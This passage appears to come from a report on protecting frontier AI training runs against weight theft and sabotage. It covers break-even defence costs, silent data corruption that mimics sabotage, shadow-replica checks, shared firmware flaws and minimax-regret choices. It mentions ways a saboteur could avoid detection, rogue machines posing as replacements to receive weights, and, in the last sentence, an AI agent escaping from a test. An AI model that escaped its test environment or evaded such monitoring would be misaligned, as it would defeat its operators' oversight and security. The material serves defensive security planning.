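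With those estimates, the operator can calculate how likely a theft would have to be for a defence to pay for itself:

break-even chance = cost of the defence ÷ (share of the risk it removes × loss from a theft)

A defence that costs $4 million a year and halves the chance of a $2 billion theft breaks even if the chance of theft without it is 4 ÷ (0.5 × 2,000) = 0.4 per cent a year. Experts who disagree about whether that chance is 2 or 20 per cent would still agree that the defence is worth buying, because both estimates are well above 0.4 per cent.

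### A loss that cannot be won back

Many planning programs add up points over time, which implies that later successes can make up for an earlier loss. In CAGE-2, for example, the defender stops losing points for a compromised machine once it restores that machine. But if an attacker steals model weights, restoring the server prevents further copying without recovering the stolen copy.

The reward that Huff and colleagues used is even less suitable, because it has no penalty for losing. Leaving aside the smaller score for choosing relevant defences, a program earns 15,000 points if it blocks all ten attackers for 15 steps and then loses, but at most 9,000 if it wins at the eighth step. The attacker also loses nothing in this model when an attempt is blocked, so it can try again. Huff and colleagues counted losses when they evaluated the finished policy, but not in the reward they used to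 train it.

The harm from a theft also continues after the training run. Gekker and colleagues warn that a theft could erase years of technological advantage. They also point out that safeguards, such as limits on harmful content, are often part of the weights. A thief who can retrain the stolen model may be able to remove them.

In a Markov decision process, the modeller can represent theft as a state with no exit and charge the full future loss on entry. Another option is to make the risk of theft a limit that no amount of training progress can offset:

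maximise expected training progress, while keeping the chance of theft during the run at or below 1 per cent

A risk allowance of 1 per cent over 90 days permits an average daily chance of about 0.011 per cent, or one in 9,000. If sending a checkpoint to another site carries a 0.2 per cent risk, the transfer uses a fifth of the allowance. The engineers then have to decide whether the transfer is worth that risk, and they can't use a month of good uptime to justify it.

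The limit should cover the whole period in which the weights are worth stealing. If the same daily risk continued for a year, the chance of theft would reach 4 per cent. The operator also has to estimate these risks, and a strict limit based on a bad estimate offers little protection.

### Faults that look like sabotage

An alert helps an operator only if attackers cause it much more often than ordinary events do. In a large training run, hardware faults produce many of the same signs as sabotage. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). Meta attributed six of these to silent data corruption (wrong results without an error message), according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). That matches the 1.4 per cent share in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). Google estimated that silent data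 corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

The share was higher in a more recent job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions, of which 37, or 5.5 per cent, came from numerical errors or silent corruption. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million, and an engineer who saw only the numbers might reasonably have suspected an intruder.

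Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes, or 80 times a day. If 5.5 per cent of those failures were numerical, a 90-day run would have almost 400 of them. Suppose a saboteur is active in one run in 100 and causes one such failure. The chance that any given numerical failure is sabotage is then about

0.01 ÷ 400 = 1 in 40,000

Even if the saboteur causes 20 failures, the chance is only about one in 2,000. An operator can't stop to investigate every failure and still finish the run, but might miss the saboteur by ignoring them all.

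A careful saboteur would avoid causing failures. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they produced silent errors. They trained identical models on each faulty server and on a healthy one, using software that made healthy machines give exactly the same results. The errors changed the gradients by at most 5.1 per cent of their size. Engineers usually watch the loss, which measures a model's prediction errors. During training from scratch, the loss looked almost the same on every server, but the weights on the faulty servers drifted away from the correct ones.

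The effect on the finished model varied. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further on specific tasks), most of the resulting models were about as accurate on faulty servers as on healthy ones. But on one server the loss jumped near the end of training, and the model got every question in that test wrong. A normal loss curve is therefore weak evidence that nobody has interfered. These experiments tested one server at a time, with random faults. A saboteur could choose which numbers to change and might do more harm with errors of the same size.

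The best available check is to repeat some of the calculations. Meta runs the same short training job on many servers, with settings that force identical results, and looks for any server whose checkpoint differs. Ma and colleagues found that checksums built into the arithmetic didn't detect the errors reliably. They propose a shadow replica, an extra group of accelerators that repeats one other group's work at each step. In a cluster with 100 groups, it would add about 1 per cent to the hardware. It would check each group once every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at 20 seconds a step, so it would have a 1 per cent chance of catching an alteration that lasted one step in one group.

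A repeat can also help to separate faults from attacks:

- **The results differ.** The cause is probably in one machine, either a defective chip or an intruder on that server. The operator can replace the server, continue the run and examine the machine offline.
- **Both results are the same, but wrong.** A random chip defect is very unlikely. The operator should look for a change in something both machines use, such as the training code, data or firmware.

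The second case is harder to notice because a shadow replica that runs altered code will produce results that match those of every other machine. Facilities therefore still need to sign code and approve changes.

Frequent failures can also make theft of the weights harder to detect, because replacement machines keep joining the run and need a copy. Salpekar and colleagues cut the delay after a failure from ten minutes to three, partly by letting recovering machines fetch the current checkpoint directly from other accelerators. The weights then needn't pass through the storage zone, so an operator that monitors copying only there might miss a rogue machine posing as a replacement. Each new machine should have to prove its identity and the state of its firmware before it receives any weights.

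### Thousands of identical machines

Reliability calculations usually treat each machine's failure as independent. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives an example from an Alibaba cluster, where each server had a 1.5 per cent chance of failing on a given day. With 1,000 GPUs, or 125 servers of eight, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.985¹²⁵, or about 85 per cent. This works for worn-out parts. A flaw in firmware that every server uses behaves differently, even if its daily chance of causing trouble is also 1.5 per cent:

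| | Independent faults | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one server fails | 85% | 1.5% |
| Average number of failed servers per day | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Chance that all 125 fail together | Practically zero | 1.5% |

A few spare servers are enough for most independent faults but useless against a shared flaw. A ranking based on the average number of failures would still treat the two as equal if their averages were the same.

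Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware bug shared across solid-state drives. Without any attack, it made drives stop accepting new data and contributed to a large increase in one class of hardware interruption. Automated tools removed the affected servers. An attacker able to exploit a similar flaw could wait and trigger it everywhere at once, leaving no healthy servers to take over.

Capable attackers also look first for flaws in shared software. RAND explains that states invest heavily in finding flaws in widely used programs because they can use the same flaw in many operations. Its example is OpenSSL, which protects much of the internet's traffic and had 21 high-severity flaws reported in nine years. If such reports arrived at random at that rate, the chance of at least one during a 90-day training run would be 44 per cent.

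The usual remedy is to buy from more than one supplier, but this can make theft of the weights more likely even as it makes a total outage less likely. Suppose half the groups of accelerators use firmware from one supplier and half from another, and each supplier's firmware has an independent 1.5 per cent chance of a serious flaw. The chance of losing every group falls from 1.5 to about 0.02 per cent, and the unaffected groups could continue the run with the method that Salpekar and colleagues describe. However, each group holds a full copy of the weights and a thief needs only one, so the chance that at least one copy is exposed rises from 1.5 to almost 3 per cent.

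To protect the weights, the operator should instead use different products for barriers that an intruder must pass in sequence, such as the login server and the storage system behind it. A thief then needs flaws in both products, so the 0.02 per cent figure applies to theft. Each additional product needs its own patches and trained staff, so this is most worthwhile for the few systems that guard the checkpoints.

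Shared causes can raise or lower the total risk. In the state example, the formula treats the state's chances of defeating the approval system on each route as independent. If the state instead defeats that system on both routes or on neither, A and C leave a risk of 0.63 × (1 − 0.28 × 0.40) = 0.56, rather than the 0.66 the formula gives. The operator has to work out what each pair of events has in common before it can tell whether assuming independence overstates or understates the risk.

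### Choosing without trusted probabilities

An operator that doesn't trust any estimate of how likely an attack is can still compare its options across several scenarios. Take a hypothetical developer that would lose $2 billion in a theft. It can leave its security as it is, buy defences A and C for $50 million a year, or isolate the cluster for $600 million a year, including the cost of slower research. Assume that isolation stops a criminal gang completely and cuts a state's chance of success to 20 per cent. The table gives the cost of the defences plus the expected loss from one serious attempt, in millions of dollars:

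| Choice | No attempt | Criminal gang | State | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new defences | 0 | 272 | 1,825 | 1,825 | 825 |
| A and C | 50 | 86 | 1,370 | 1,370 | 370 |
| Isolation | 600 | 600 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 |

Under a worst-case rule, the operator picks the option whose worst loss is smallest, which is isolation. A minimax-regret rule compares each option with the best one for the same scenario:

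regret = loss from this choice − lowest loss available in that scenario

If nobody attacks, an operator that isolated its cluster has wasted $600 million. If a state attacks, an operator that bought A and C loses $370 million more than it would have with isolation. Under the minimax-regret rule, the operator chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, so it buys A and C.

Sensitivity tests show how far the estimates can change before the choice does. If a state is the only possible attacker, A and C have the lowest expected loss as long as the annual chance of an attempt is between about 10 and 60 per cent. If an operator's experts all give estimates within that range, they don't need to agree. Isolation becomes the minimax-regret choice if C cuts a state's chance of copying by less than about 12 per cent, rather than the assumed 30. The operator should therefore spend its testing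 money on finding out whether a skilled team can get round the approval system.

Both rules give an improbable scenario as much influence as a likely one. A worst-case rule can therefore lead an operator to give up useful work over a remote danger. Suppose the developer could also postpone the run for a year, which would cost $700 million whatever attackers did. The worst-case rule would require postponing even if the chance of a state attack were one in a million.

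Under minimax regret, adding an option that the operator rejects can also change its choice between the other options. With postponement available, the largest regret from A and C rises to $670 million, because postponing would have been much better if a state attacked. Isolation still has a largest regret of $600 million and postponement has one of $700 million, so the operator now chooses isolation over A and C. Before using the rule, the operator should therefore agree on which options are realistic and check whether removing any of them changes the answer.

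Both rules still require judgement about the attacks. The 0.66 and 0.20 chances of success used to calculate the table are guesses, and so is the $2 billion loss. The table also has no column for a dishonest administrator or an AI agent that escapes from a test, and the operator can't calculate its regret in a scenario that nobody thought to include.
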